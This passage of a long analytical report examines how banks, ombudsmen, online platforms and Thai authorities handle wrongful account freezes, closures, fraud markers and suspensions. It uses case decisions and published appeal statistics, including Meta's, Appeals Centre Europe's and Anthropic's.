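| 2022/23 | 2,683 | 26% | 8.5 |
| 2023/24 | 3,858 | 36% | 9.5 |
| 2024/25 | about 4,000 | Not published | about 8.8 |

The only uphold rate available for 2025/26 is the average for all financial products. It fell to 30% from 34% the year before, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. That average can't show whether customers did better or worse in disputes about account closures.

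The last column of the table overstates how many people challenge a financial-crime exit, because the complaints also cover dormant accounts, commercial decisions and freezes. A narrower category covers closures involving financial-crime concerns or a politically exposed person, meaning someone who holds a prominent public position or is close to someone who does. Those complaints rose from 243 in 2020/21 to 705 in 2023/24. Even if all 705 were about financial crime, that would be about one complaint for every 580 exits.

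The service resolved 3,160 of these complaints in 2023/24 and upheld 36%, so customers won about 1,140. As with reversals inside a bank, the uphold rate depends on which customers appeal, so it isn't the share of all closures that are wrong. Dividing 1,140 by that year's 408,218 exits gives 0.3%, which is no better as an error rate, since it would be accurate only if everyone who didn't complain was rightly excluded.

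The rise in the uphold rate is also hard to interpret. Banks may have treated customers worse, or ombudsmen may have become stricter. Nigel Farage's dispute with Coutts was in the news for much of that summer, so customers with good cases may have learned that they could complain.

Uphold rates are also an unreliable count of mistakes, because an ombudsman decides whether the bank acted fairly on what it knew. An innocent customer can lose if the bank's suspicion was reasonable, and a fraudster can win if the bank gave too little notice.

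### Innocent customers who lose

On 1 October 2025, software at Kroo, a British online bank, wrongly flagged a customer's regular payment to another account in his own name. Kroo restricted his whole account from 3.20am until 5.07pm, lifting the restriction after he had confirmed the payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6048841* does not specify whether software or an employee imposed the restriction, though the early hour suggests software. The customer had to make eleven payments by hand, and Kroo gave him £40.

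The ombudsman rejected the complaint, writing that it was not for him to tell Kroo how to set up its fraud detection. He reasoned that banks have to make a commercial judgement about risk, and that any system will sometimes flag a genuine payment.

The result seems reasonable, since Kroo contacted the customer and lifted the restriction the same day, but the ombudsman's reasoning is more troubling. He held that Kroo had reasonable grounds to restrict the whole account because its software had flagged one payment. By that reasoning, a flag justifies a freeze equally well whether the system's flags are right 8% or 89% of the time. He also didn't examine whether holding the one payment would have been enough, which would have been the first question under the Wells Fargo order.

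A bill the British government introduced in May 2026 could reinforce this deference. It would require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if the firm complied with the relevant Financial Conduct Authority rules as they were intended. If the rules let banks set their own fraud thresholds, customers may find it harder to argue that a threshold was unfair.

In New Zealand, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme has upheld account closures on slender grounds. In its *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026), James sold a custom-made identification card for NZ$50. The buyer complained to James's bank, which suspected fraud, froze the account and later closed it. James promptly sent screenshots of his emails with the buyer. He said the buyer had merely changed his mind and the freeze had disrupted his benefit payments. The scheme decided the bank had acted fairly and given him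 reasonable time before closing the account.

Someone sent NZ$1,756 to Bianca's account as the result of a fraud, and she helped the bank return it. The bank closed all three of her accounts anyway. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme accepted that she was innocent, but found that this did not limit the bank's discretion to close her accounts (*Bank entitled to close customer’s accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction*, 2026). The bank could have warned her instead, but didn't have to.

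A person's complaint started the process in both cases, so the cases provide no evidence about fraud software. They do show how little a bank needs in order to keep a closure in place, whatever raised the suspicion.

One argument for this deference is that the bank, not the ombudsman, would pay the fine if a customer it was forced to keep turned out to be laundering money. Another is that banks, like other businesses, can choose their customers within limits. But banks are harder to live without than most businesses, because a person can hardly receive a salary without one, and this approach leaves all the harm from the bank's caution with someone who did nothing wrong.

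### Winning on the bank's conduct

Customers do better when they complain about delay or poor communication. Joanna, a New Zealander who had already lost NZ$10,000 to a scam, unwittingly became a money mule when she agreed to receive NZ$4,200 from someone who promised to recover her loss. The bank froze her accounts for four months and told her she could use only her wages. But she had just been made redundant and was living on weekly transfers from her husband, which she couldn't use.

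Joanna heard nothing from the fraud team for three months. She accepted NZ$1,200 for the stress, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank not to blame for scam loss, but its communication was poor* (2025). Her case also shows that exempting wages from a freeze does not help people who live on other income.

The fraud detection system at Isabel's bank reacted to her cryptocurrency purchases twice, in July and August 2025. The first time, the bank restored her access the next morning after she spoke to an employee. The second time, she confirmed the payment by phone, but the bank blocked her again later that day and did not answer her questions until she complained. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) criticised the bank's communication but considered its inquiries reasonable. The bank raised its offer from NZ$250 to NZ$500 and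 agreed to review its emails and train staff.

Some complaints are about freezes that continue after the reason for them has gone. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank too slow to unfreeze accounts after receiving information about dispute* (2025), a customer named Richard promptly showed his bank that a suspect payment was part of a dispute among company directors. The bank took 16 days to lift the freeze on his three accounts, then kept a hold on the last NZ$360 for seven weeks.

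Awards of this size barely change a bank's incentives. Suppose 1 in 100 wrongly frozen customers takes the case to an ombudsman, 36% of them win, and each winner gets £500. The expected cost to the bank of each wrongful freeze is then:

0.01 × 0.36 × £500 = £1.80

Case fees would add a few pounds, which is far too little under the earlier threshold formula to make the bank look for more evidence before freezing an account.

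### How a fraud marker spreads one bank's mistake

The consequences are worse if the bank also reports the customer to Cifas, which runs Britain's largest fraud database. Hundreds of member banks, lenders, insurers and telecoms firms check the database when someone applies for a product. An entry, or marker, can stay there for up to six years. The bank doesn't have to tell the customer about it, so the customer may first learn of it when another firm turns them down.

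Cifas members are free to accept a customer who has a marker, but Lipson reported that many are likely to refuse. Refusals from several firms can therefore all rest on one bank's judgement. A customer can ask Cifas for a copy of the entry and complain to the firm that filed it, then to Cifas and finally to the ombudsman.

A marker requires stronger proof than a freeze because it does so much damage. Cifas's *National Fraud Database Principles* requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, with evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". The customer's conduct must also fit one of Cifas's categories, and the firm must normally have refused or ended a product because of fraud.

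In cases involving suspected money mules, ombudsmen apply a two-part test. The bank must show that fraudulent money entered the account, and it must have strong evidence that the customer was knowingly dishonest. It should also give the customer a chance to explain. A software alert alone can't meet this test. Neither can proof that the money was stolen, because an innocent seller may also receive stolen money.

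Zopa, another British bank, failed this test over a payment of £140. An 18-year-old had opened an account in July 2025 to sell tickets. The next day a buyer paid him and almost immediately disputed the payment. Zopa saw that he had spent the money at once. It closed the account and filed a marker without asking for his side.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6164429*, the investigator first sided with the young man, then changed his mind when Zopa produced further fraud reports. The ombudsman disagreed with the investigator's revised view. The buyer had complained about not receiving a service, which matched the seller's story, and there was evidence that a ticket intermediary had released a ticket to her. The ombudsman ordered Zopa to remove the marker. She did not order Zopa to take the young man back as a customer, and she awarded no compensation because he had not sent enough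 evidence of harm.

Zopa's failure to ask mattered because evidence is easiest to find early. The screenshots the young man eventually produced had no dates, and the ombudsman thought he might well have had better ones at the time. Another customer waited much longer, until July 2025, to challenge a marker that TSB had filed in February 2023 after he failed to answer its questions. He blamed a housemate but had no messages or details to support this. The Financial Ombudsman Service left the marker in place in *DRN-6276164*, citing several fraud reports, his inconsistent account and his earlier silence.

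A bank can also spread another firm's mistake by relying on that firm's information. In a dispute over a marker filed by Tesco Bank, an investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service said that the bank couldn't fairly rely on what other firms had told it and needed to show that it had investigated the matter itself. Tesco Bank disagreed. The investigator's principle is sound, because otherwise two banks could each cite the other's suspicion as evidence.

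New Zealand has a similar fraud data exchange, and its ombudsman applied much the same standard in Howard's case. His son had been using his bank card, and NZ$300 from a scam passed quickly through the account. Howard answered the bank's questions the same day and promised screenshots. The next day, before they arrived, the bank told him it would close his accounts, and it reported him as a complicit mule. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank lacked sufficient evidence to report customer as complicit in scam* (2026) recommended that the bank amend its report, apologise and pay NZ$500. The closure stood because the bank needed only a reasonable suspicion to close his accounts.

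It is unclear how many British markers are wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas in 2022/23 and upheld 31% of such complaints. Cifas told Lipson that the number overturned was extremely low compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. That comparison has the same flaw as the closure figures, and the flaw may be worse here because people who don't know about a marker can't complain about it.

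### Going to court

A court can order a bank to return money, and a lawsuit can force it to disclose evidence it would rather keep private. In the class action over Bank of America's benefit cards, the bank failed again in September 2025 to stop the customers' lawyers from questioning its executives under oath, according to Law360's *BofA Still Can't Block Exec Depositions In COVID Fraud MDL* (2025). The case has not yet gone to trial.

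Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, is suing the same bank. Horn says it suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 locked inside and almost ruined the business. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported in October 2026 that he still didn't have the money after 18 months. He also wants the lawsuit to win protections for other customers. The case is unfinished and these are only Horn's claims. The length of the freeze doesn't show whether software or an employee started it.

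Even if Horn is right, a bank might understandably hesitate to release the money. Criminals often use precious metals to move their proceeds, and US authorities have just punished a bank for lax controls. Law360's *BofA Hit With $1.21B In AML, Sanctions Penalties* reports that the Treasury fined Bank of America $1.21 billion. Suspicion can justify keeping Horn's money while the bank investigates, but that justification weakens with each month that passes without an outcome.

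American law gives banks broad power to close accounts. Donald Trump's lawsuit against Capital One is a prominent test of that power, according to Law360's *Trump's Capital One Suit Tests Vast Debanking Powers*. A ruling against the bank could help other customers, but a case about a closure won't necessarily settle how long a bank may keep a customer's money.

Most people can't afford to go to court. Tim Thomas, a director of a British law firm that handles 40 to 60 disputes a year over account closures and markers, told Lipson that suing over inaccurate personal data is "extremely expensive". He usually has more success negotiating with banks directly, but removing one client's marker took two years.

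### The right to a basic account

Someone who can't recover an account may be able to insist on a new one. Under the EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, anyone legally resident in the EU, including people with no fixed address, has the right to a basic account. The account must let them receive money, withdraw cash, pay by card and make transfers and direct debits. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application.

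The directive also limits closures. A bank can close a basic account if the customer deliberately used it for illegal purposes, gave false information to get it, left it unused for more than two years, is no longer legally resident or has opened another suitable account in the same country. Member states can add a few specific grounds. Under the directive's own grounds, Bianca's innocence would have mattered, because unknowingly receiving stolen money isn't deliberate illegal use.

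A bank must still refuse to open a basic account if doing so would breach money-laundering law, and customers may struggle to pass the checks if another bank suspects them. The right to a basic account also belongs only to consumers, so Atilio Andrade could have claimed one for personal spending but not for his remittance business.

France extends the right to an account to organisations. If a bank refuses them, they can ask the Banque de France, the central bank, to designate one that must accept them. Koffi Agodjro's mosque could therefore have sought a new account without proving why it lost its old one.

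Britain kept its own version of the EU rules, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank accounts* notes that basic accounts have separate rules on notice. Some British banks may also offer a basic account to a person with a Cifas marker. None of these rights releases money already frozen, but a new account can receive the person's next wage payment.

### Which customers get help in time

Suppose a bank freezes a woman's only account on the day her wages arrive, and she complains at once. The bank may take about three weeks to answer. If she then goes to the ombudsman, which closes fewer than half of its complaints within three months, she could miss three or four rent payments before she gets a decision. The ombudsman can prioritise vulnerable customers, but she still has to pay for food and rent while she waits. Having a month's spending in an account at another bank would help her more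 than any right of appeal.

Notice of closure gives the customer more time, but the ombudsman is still likely to rule after the account has closed, when the bank has little reason to reopen it. If the customer complains on the first day and the bank takes the full eight weeks to answer, the ombudsman has 34 days left of the 90 days' notice in new British contracts. Under older contracts with two months' notice, less than a week remains.

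Even a slow appeal can help people with fraud markers. The young ticket seller waited until spring 2026 for a decision, but removing the marker may have spared him years of refusals. A business can also benefit from a slow lawsuit if it has enough cash elsewhere to survive the wait.

The Financial Ombudsman Service will introduce a registration stage for complaints, so that investigators receive only cases that are ready to investigate. This should speed up well-documented complaints. It could delay complaints from customers who can't get their statements and messages because the bank has blocked their online banking, unless the service requests those records from the bank.

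## Appeals against account suspensions by online platforms

A British bank may take 15 days to answer a complaint about a frozen account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took a median of 0.9 hours to decide EU users' complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts in the first half of 2025. Online platforms also make far more of these decisions than banks do. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million decisions that eight social media platforms reported to an EU database in the second half of 2025. Software makes many of these decisions alone. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

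### The three steps in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users three ways to find out about an account suspension and contest it. Under Article 17, the company must give the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains that the statement must be clear and specific, and that it is required for restricted accounts as well as removed posts. The company must also disclose any use of automation, and it sends a copy of the statement, without personal data, to a public database.

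Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets the user complain to the company. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure, the company must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". This applies even if a person made the original decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR usually stops applying once a person has been meaningfully involved. But supervision is a vague term, and the text doesn't clearly require someone to read every complaint.

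Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has up to 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

The statements of reasons are less informative than lawmakers intended. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta marked none of its statements as fully automated, although its reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers considered implausible because X had acted on the content the same day users posted it. Atilio Andrade's bank gave a similarly incomplete explanation when it denied using AI to close accounts.

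### How many suspensions Instagram reverses

Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives unusually full figures for accounts terminated in the EU from January to June 2025. Most were terminated under "account integrity", a category that includes fake accounts. Subtracting that category from the total gives the figures for accounts terminated for other reasons.

| | Account integrity | All other grounds | Total |
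|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts terminated | 37.2 million | 6.5 million | 43.7 million |
| Share terminated by automation | 99% | 52% | 92% |
| Complaints | 8.5 million | 3.4 million | 11.9 million |
| Accounts restored after a complaint | 2.9 million | 1.7 million | 4.6 million |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 34% | 51% | 39% |
| Restored, as a share of terminations | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Meta therefore reversed about 39% of the terminations that users complained about, or 11% of all terminations. For grounds other than account integrity, it restored roughly one account for every four it terminated. These shares are approximate because some complaints and restorations relate to terminations from an earlier period.

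These figures, like those for banks' reversals, are not error rates. Meta gives a similar warning about a related measure, the share of automatically removed content that it later restores. On Instagram, that share ranged from 6.1% for Spanish to 22.1% for Danish. The gap may arise because the software makes more mistakes in Danish or because Danes complain more.

The speed is impressive, but it raises doubts about how closely anyone reviews the complaints. If each reviewer works 120 productive hours a month, as assumed earlier, Meta would need about 5,500 reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each of the 11.9 million complaints about terminated accounts, or about 275 to spend one minute on each. Meta doesn't publish how long its staff spend on a complaint.

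In October 2025, the European Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. If that is right, reviewers often see only the information used for the first decision, which was the main flaw in Bank of America's filter. Companies that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

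### Why the outside bodies' figures look so high

Very few users take a dispute beyond the platform's internal complaint process. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, counts 14,989 disputes that users took to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The outside bodies found against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided.

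Users can win disputes without an independent reviewer finding the platform wrong, so that percentage doesn't mean reviewers faulted the platforms six times out of seven. The clearest example is Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without reviewing the content.

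Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, of which 7,378 were defaults. Let d be the share of default decisions and r the share of reviewed cases that the user wins. The share of all decisions that go against the platform is then:

d + (1 − d) × r

With d at 71.7% and r at 59%, the result is 88%. It would have been 72% even if the reviewers had always agreed with the platform.

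The published rates differ mainly in what they count:

| Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 30% reversed | All internal appeals in the DSA's first two years |
| 39% reversed | Internal complaints in late 2025 with a known outcome (Maynard) |
| 52% overturned | Disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that outside bodies closed in early 2025 |
| 59% overturned | Cases in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content |
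| 35% overturned | Account suspensions in which it saw the content |
| 85.5% against the platform | All outside decisions in late 2025, with defaults not separated (Maynard) |
| 88% against the platform | All of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, including defaults |

The 30% and 52% figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The averages also combine companies with very different results. In Maynard's tally, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided and YouTube reversed 9.6%. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for 17.8 million complaints.

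Suspended users fare worst when they appeal to an outside body. They sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them within its remit, but the centre received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text from the user's profile. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the centre said that platforms, regulators and dispute bodies were working on common standards to fix this.

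The procedure can work when the platform takes part. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, then sent the centre the post that had caused the suspension. The reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out their decision.

A user who wins by default may gain nothing, because the platform can ignore the decision. Meta received 241 outside decisions about Instagram in the first half of 2025, and 195 went against it. It reported implementing the decisions in 23% of disputes. Users also wait much longer at this stage, an average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe.

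### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

Tens of thousands of people complained in 2025 that Meta had banned them by mistake, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC. Some had lost family photos or their business pages, and some feared the police would come.

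David, from Aberdeen, lost his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts on 4 June, and Meta rejected his appeal. The company restored the accounts and apologised for its mistake within hours of journalists asking about him on 3 July, according to Arise News' *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations*. Another user, Ryan, got his account back after two months, but Meta banned him from Instagram again, and from Facebook for the first time, hours after the BBC asked about his experience. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* reported that Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, was still waiting after about 130 days, although he said Meta had told him an appeal would take one or two.

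These cases are consistent with the 0.9-hour median, since half of all complaints can take longer, and some can take months. David's appeal shows that a quick rejection doesn't help someone who needs a reviewer to look properly. As at Bank of America, people who reached the press got help that others with the same problem did not.

Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied any wider problem, according to TechRound. It said it enforced its rules with AI and human oversight. Users blamed the AI, though the news reports don't establish what software and staff each did in these cases. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reported that more than 36,000 people had signed a petition, and that users often needed a Meta Verified subscription to reach a person. Meta was also dealing with real abuse, and in July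 it removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children.

Schneider (2025) noted in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta changed its rules that month so that it could disable an account merely for liking or saving child abuse content. The change came too late to explain David's ban, but a single mistaken tap could now get someone's account disabled.

The DSA would have helped few of the people in these stories. Aberdeen and Calgary are outside the EU, so David and Doak could not rely on it. Even an EU user accused of the same offence could not go to Appeals Centre Europe, which doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material. Another certified body might accept the case, but users accused of something this serious have fewer places to appeal.

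Meta set up the Oversight Board as a further layer of review for its moderation decisions. The board took its first case about a permanently disabled account only in 2026, after Meta referred it. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The board upheld the ban in June but criticised unclear rules and the lack of temporary suspensions on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures*. Temporary suspensions would give Meta a milder option than a permanent ban, much as a bank can place a hold instead of freezing an account.

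### Account bans at an AI company

AI companies also ban users. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

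| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

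The share of successful appeals against Anthropic's account bans tripled in the latest period. The published counts are not enough to tell whether Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously, because they don't show why it banned the accounts, how many bans were fully automated or how long appeals took.

They also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If the only wrongful bans were those that Anthropic overturned, there were 42,000. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people who open many accounts to get round the rules have little reason to appeal. But honest users who move to another AI company don't appeal either.

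According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, people whose individual Claude accounts have been banned for breaking the company's usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account. They also have to log in to reach the appeal form. But a ban can affect a whole company's access at once, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

Anthropic publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for certain features of Claude.ai, but some banned users in the EU may not have all of the Act's appeal rights. The duty to give reasons applies to any service that stores users' content, while the appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms that also spread it to the public. Someone banned over a private conversation may therefore get an explanation but have no right to an outside review under the Act.

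### What banks could copy

Platforms have an easier task than banks. They don't hold people's wages, although a suspended account can cost a small business its income. A platform that restores the wrong account can usually suspend it again, whereas a fraudster can empty a restored bank account within minutes. Platforms also have no equivalent of the ban on tipping off suspects, so they can normally show users the posts that led to a suspension. Their failure to send even those posts to Appeals Centre Europe suggests that secrecy law is only one reason outside reviewers lack evidence.

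Published counts would be the easiest feature of the platforms' systems for banks to adopt. Each bank could report how many accounts it froze and closed, how many customers complained, how many decisions it reversed and how long the reversals took. These totals would not reveal detection thresholds to criminals. The British regulator can't publish even the number of financial-crime exits at each bank. The platforms' experience shows that the rules would need to define "automated decision" precisely, or banks would count such decisions differently.

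Article 20's approach to complaints would also suit banks. A customer would get a reviewer without first proving that software alone had imposed the freeze. The bank would still need to let the customer submit new evidence, such as an invoice, and give the reviewer time to check it.

Default decisions need more caution when they involve bank accounts. An ombudsman's decision can bind a British bank, so a customer who won because the bank missed the deadline for sending its file would get the money. That would give banks a strong reason to send the file on time, but it could also release stolen money to a criminal. The rule could instead release only enough for rent and food until the bank produces its evidence.

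Banks would do better not to copy the DSA's suspensions for people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all at YouTube, according to Maynard. Fraudsters might well flood a bank with appeals, but an innocent customer who writes three times without the right document can look much the same and may have no other way to get the money back.

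## Undoing wrongful freezes on a national scale

An ombudsman can take months to decide a case about one account. After a crackdown on mule accounts also froze those of shopkeepers and street vendors across Thailand, the authorities promised in September 2025 to unfreeze innocent customers' accounts within hours.

The crackdown rested on an emergency decree that took effect on 13 April 2025, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Regulation on Technology Crimes*. The decree set up a centre in the digital ministry with the power to suspend transactions in accounts connected with online crime, as LawPlus' *Financial institutions and business operators are liable to damages* (2025) explains. A suspension can last seven days, after which the bank must lift it unless the police or the Anti-Money Laundering Office has issued a seizure order.

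Banks and the centre then widened their tracing to every account that had received money from a mule account, the central bank said in The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). They were trying to make up for lost time, because stolen money leaves in three minutes but victims take more than 18 hours on average to notice, the central bank's governor said in a speech reported in East & Partners' *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams After Public Losses* (2025).

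### How a noodle seller gets caught

Gangs used to pass money through several mule accounts and then buy cryptocurrency. By September they were also using mule accounts to buy goods for resale, first from large retailers and then from small vendors, according to The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025).

Suppose a scam victim sends 100,000 baht (about $3,000) to mule account A. Within minutes the gang moves 60,000 baht to account B and 40,000 to account C. It uses the money in account B to buy cryptocurrency. Someone using account C buys an air conditioner for 25,000 baht, scans a QR code to pay 60 baht for noodles and withdraws the rest in cash. The victim reports the scam the next day.

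| Account | Stolen money received (baht) | Stolen money still there | Whole balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule account A | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mule account B | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mule account C | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Appliance shop | 25,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 |
| Noodle seller | 60 | 60 | 8,000 |

Freezing the three mule accounts recovers nothing. The only stolen money left in the banks is 25,060 baht held by two sellers, who have already handed over an air conditioner and a bowl of noodles in exchange. Officials who want to repay victims therefore have a reason to trace the money to the sellers. But if the sellers never get it back, the loss moves from the victim to them, and they are innocent too.

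Holds on the traced sums would restrain 25,060 baht. Freezing both sellers' accounts would lock up 308,000 baht to secure the same money.

As the central bank describes it, the tracing reaches the noodle seller but not the butcher she pays. That limit holds only if banks label accounts correctly. If a bank records the seller's account as a suspected mule account, the butcher also appears to have received money from a mule, and the tracing can start again from an innocent person.

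### Holds on paper, freezes in practice

The digital ministry denied that it was freezing accounts. In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the ministry's permanent secretary said that a suspension covered only the money that came from a suspicious account, and that a full freeze required a formal police order.

Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) collected customer complaints from a Facebook page. They describe harsher treatment, but don't include the banks' side. One account holder reported losing access twice over the same transfer of 860 baht, because a police division sent a second order to the bank's head office after the branch had lifted the first. A merchant reported submitting 20 kilograms of documents and waiting almost two months for an account to be unfrozen.

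A hospital doctor in Bangkok lost the use of nine accounts, including those that received his salary, according to The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025). He said a gang had used his ID number to open an electronic wallet for stolen money, though he had not sold the gang anything.

Some customers saw negative balances. In The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), the central bank explained that when the police ordered a bank to freeze more money than an account held, the bank's system showed the difference as a minus figure. An unrelated technical fault on 1 September had also left some accounts showing outdated balances.

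The police ordered some of the restrictions, and it is unclear how many were imposed by software alone. Trairong Phiwpan, the head of the cyber police, said that banks also automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, which could include the account of an honest seller of electrical appliances.

### Ten thousand a week, not three million

Banks flagged an average of 10,000 accounts a week as suspicious that month, according to the central bank in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025). Customers could wait 72 hours or longer for banks to release their accounts. Officials said the figure was not a significant increase, although the central bank had also said that wider tracing was causing more suspensions. The two statements could both be true if the total changed little but more of the accounts belonged to traders.

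Tomas (2025), in *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers’ Accounts*, reported a much larger figure, saying that banks had frozen more than three million accounts in the push against scams. The central bank had given that figure on 19 August, before the September uproar, as the total suspended by July, according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand to limit daily transfers to 50,000 baht* (2025). The total had been growing for years. Bangkok Post's *BOT clamps down on mule accounts* reported that it had already reached 1.75 million accounts by December 2024, belonging to 134,000 depositors, or about 13 each. At 10,000 a week, freezing three million accounts would take almost six years.

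The official counts don't fully agree either. In September 2025 the governor cited "over 2.8 million" mule accounts, fewer than the August figure. The digital minister later counted 1.18 million accounts frozen between November 2023 and January 2026, according to The Nation. The agencies may be counting different kinds of restriction.

The low number of releases needs equally careful interpretation. Of 100 complaints to the national 1441 hotline, 11 led the centre to release an account immediately. Pattaya Mail quoted a central bank official who attributed this to "verification limitations". The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) attributed it to a direct link between most of the other accounts and the fraudulent money trail.

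If the problem was verification, many of the other 89 customers may have been innocent. A link to the money trail doesn't prove they were guilty, because the noodle seller has one too. However, the ministry said the accounts it refused to release showed behaviour consistent with mule accounts, which is stronger evidence if someone checked more than the link.

Of more than 1,300 people who contacted the centre, only 300 gave the necessary details: a name, an ID number, an account number and the name of the bank.

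### The repair

Officials met on Sunday 14 September and announced changes the next day. Banks were to hold only the suspect sum and, the same night, tell the customer by text message or in the banking app what had happened and what to do. The notice would state the exact amount held, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts*.

Banks would unfreeze innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. A bank had two hours to send its information to the hotline centre, which then had about two hours to respond. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the authorities would review cases in three daily rounds, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Someone who complained just after the evening round would wait 16 hours for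 the next one and perhaps two more for the result, which would meet the one-day target but miss the four-hour one.

The most ambitious promise was to unfreeze innocent customers' accounts automatically, without waiting for a complaint. The central bank expected to have this working within a week. It would help people who never appeal, such as a vendor who doesn't know which agency to call, but it requires a way to identify innocent customers from the data. The centre's reviewers already checked whether an account's transactions looked normal and whether its owner was on a police or anti-money-laundering watchlist. Software could do both checks and would probably clear a noodle seller with hundreds of small payments a day, but it might not clear a trader who had just made an unusually large sale.

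### Did the authorities meet their targets?

The best early evidence is discouraging. On 16 September, the police promised to restore innocent customers' access within 12 hours. Over the next two days, they received requests to unlock 618 accounts, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thai police handle over 600 bank account unlock requests in two days*.

| Outcome | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | 17 |
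| Linked to criminal cases | 128 |
| Still under review | 473 |

Only 333 of the requests arrived on the second day. Even if all of those were still under review, at least 140 from the first day were too. These figures cover only the first two days of a new procedure and only requests made through the police, so banks may have done better.

The figures don't prove that the police broke their promise, because the targets may not count the time spent on verification. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that the central bank told banks to lift a suspension within a day, and often within three to four hours, once they had verified the customer's innocence. If the time limit starts only then, a bank can spend two weeks on verification, release the account an hour later and still meet the target. A useful target would run from the start of the suspension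 and include undecided cases.

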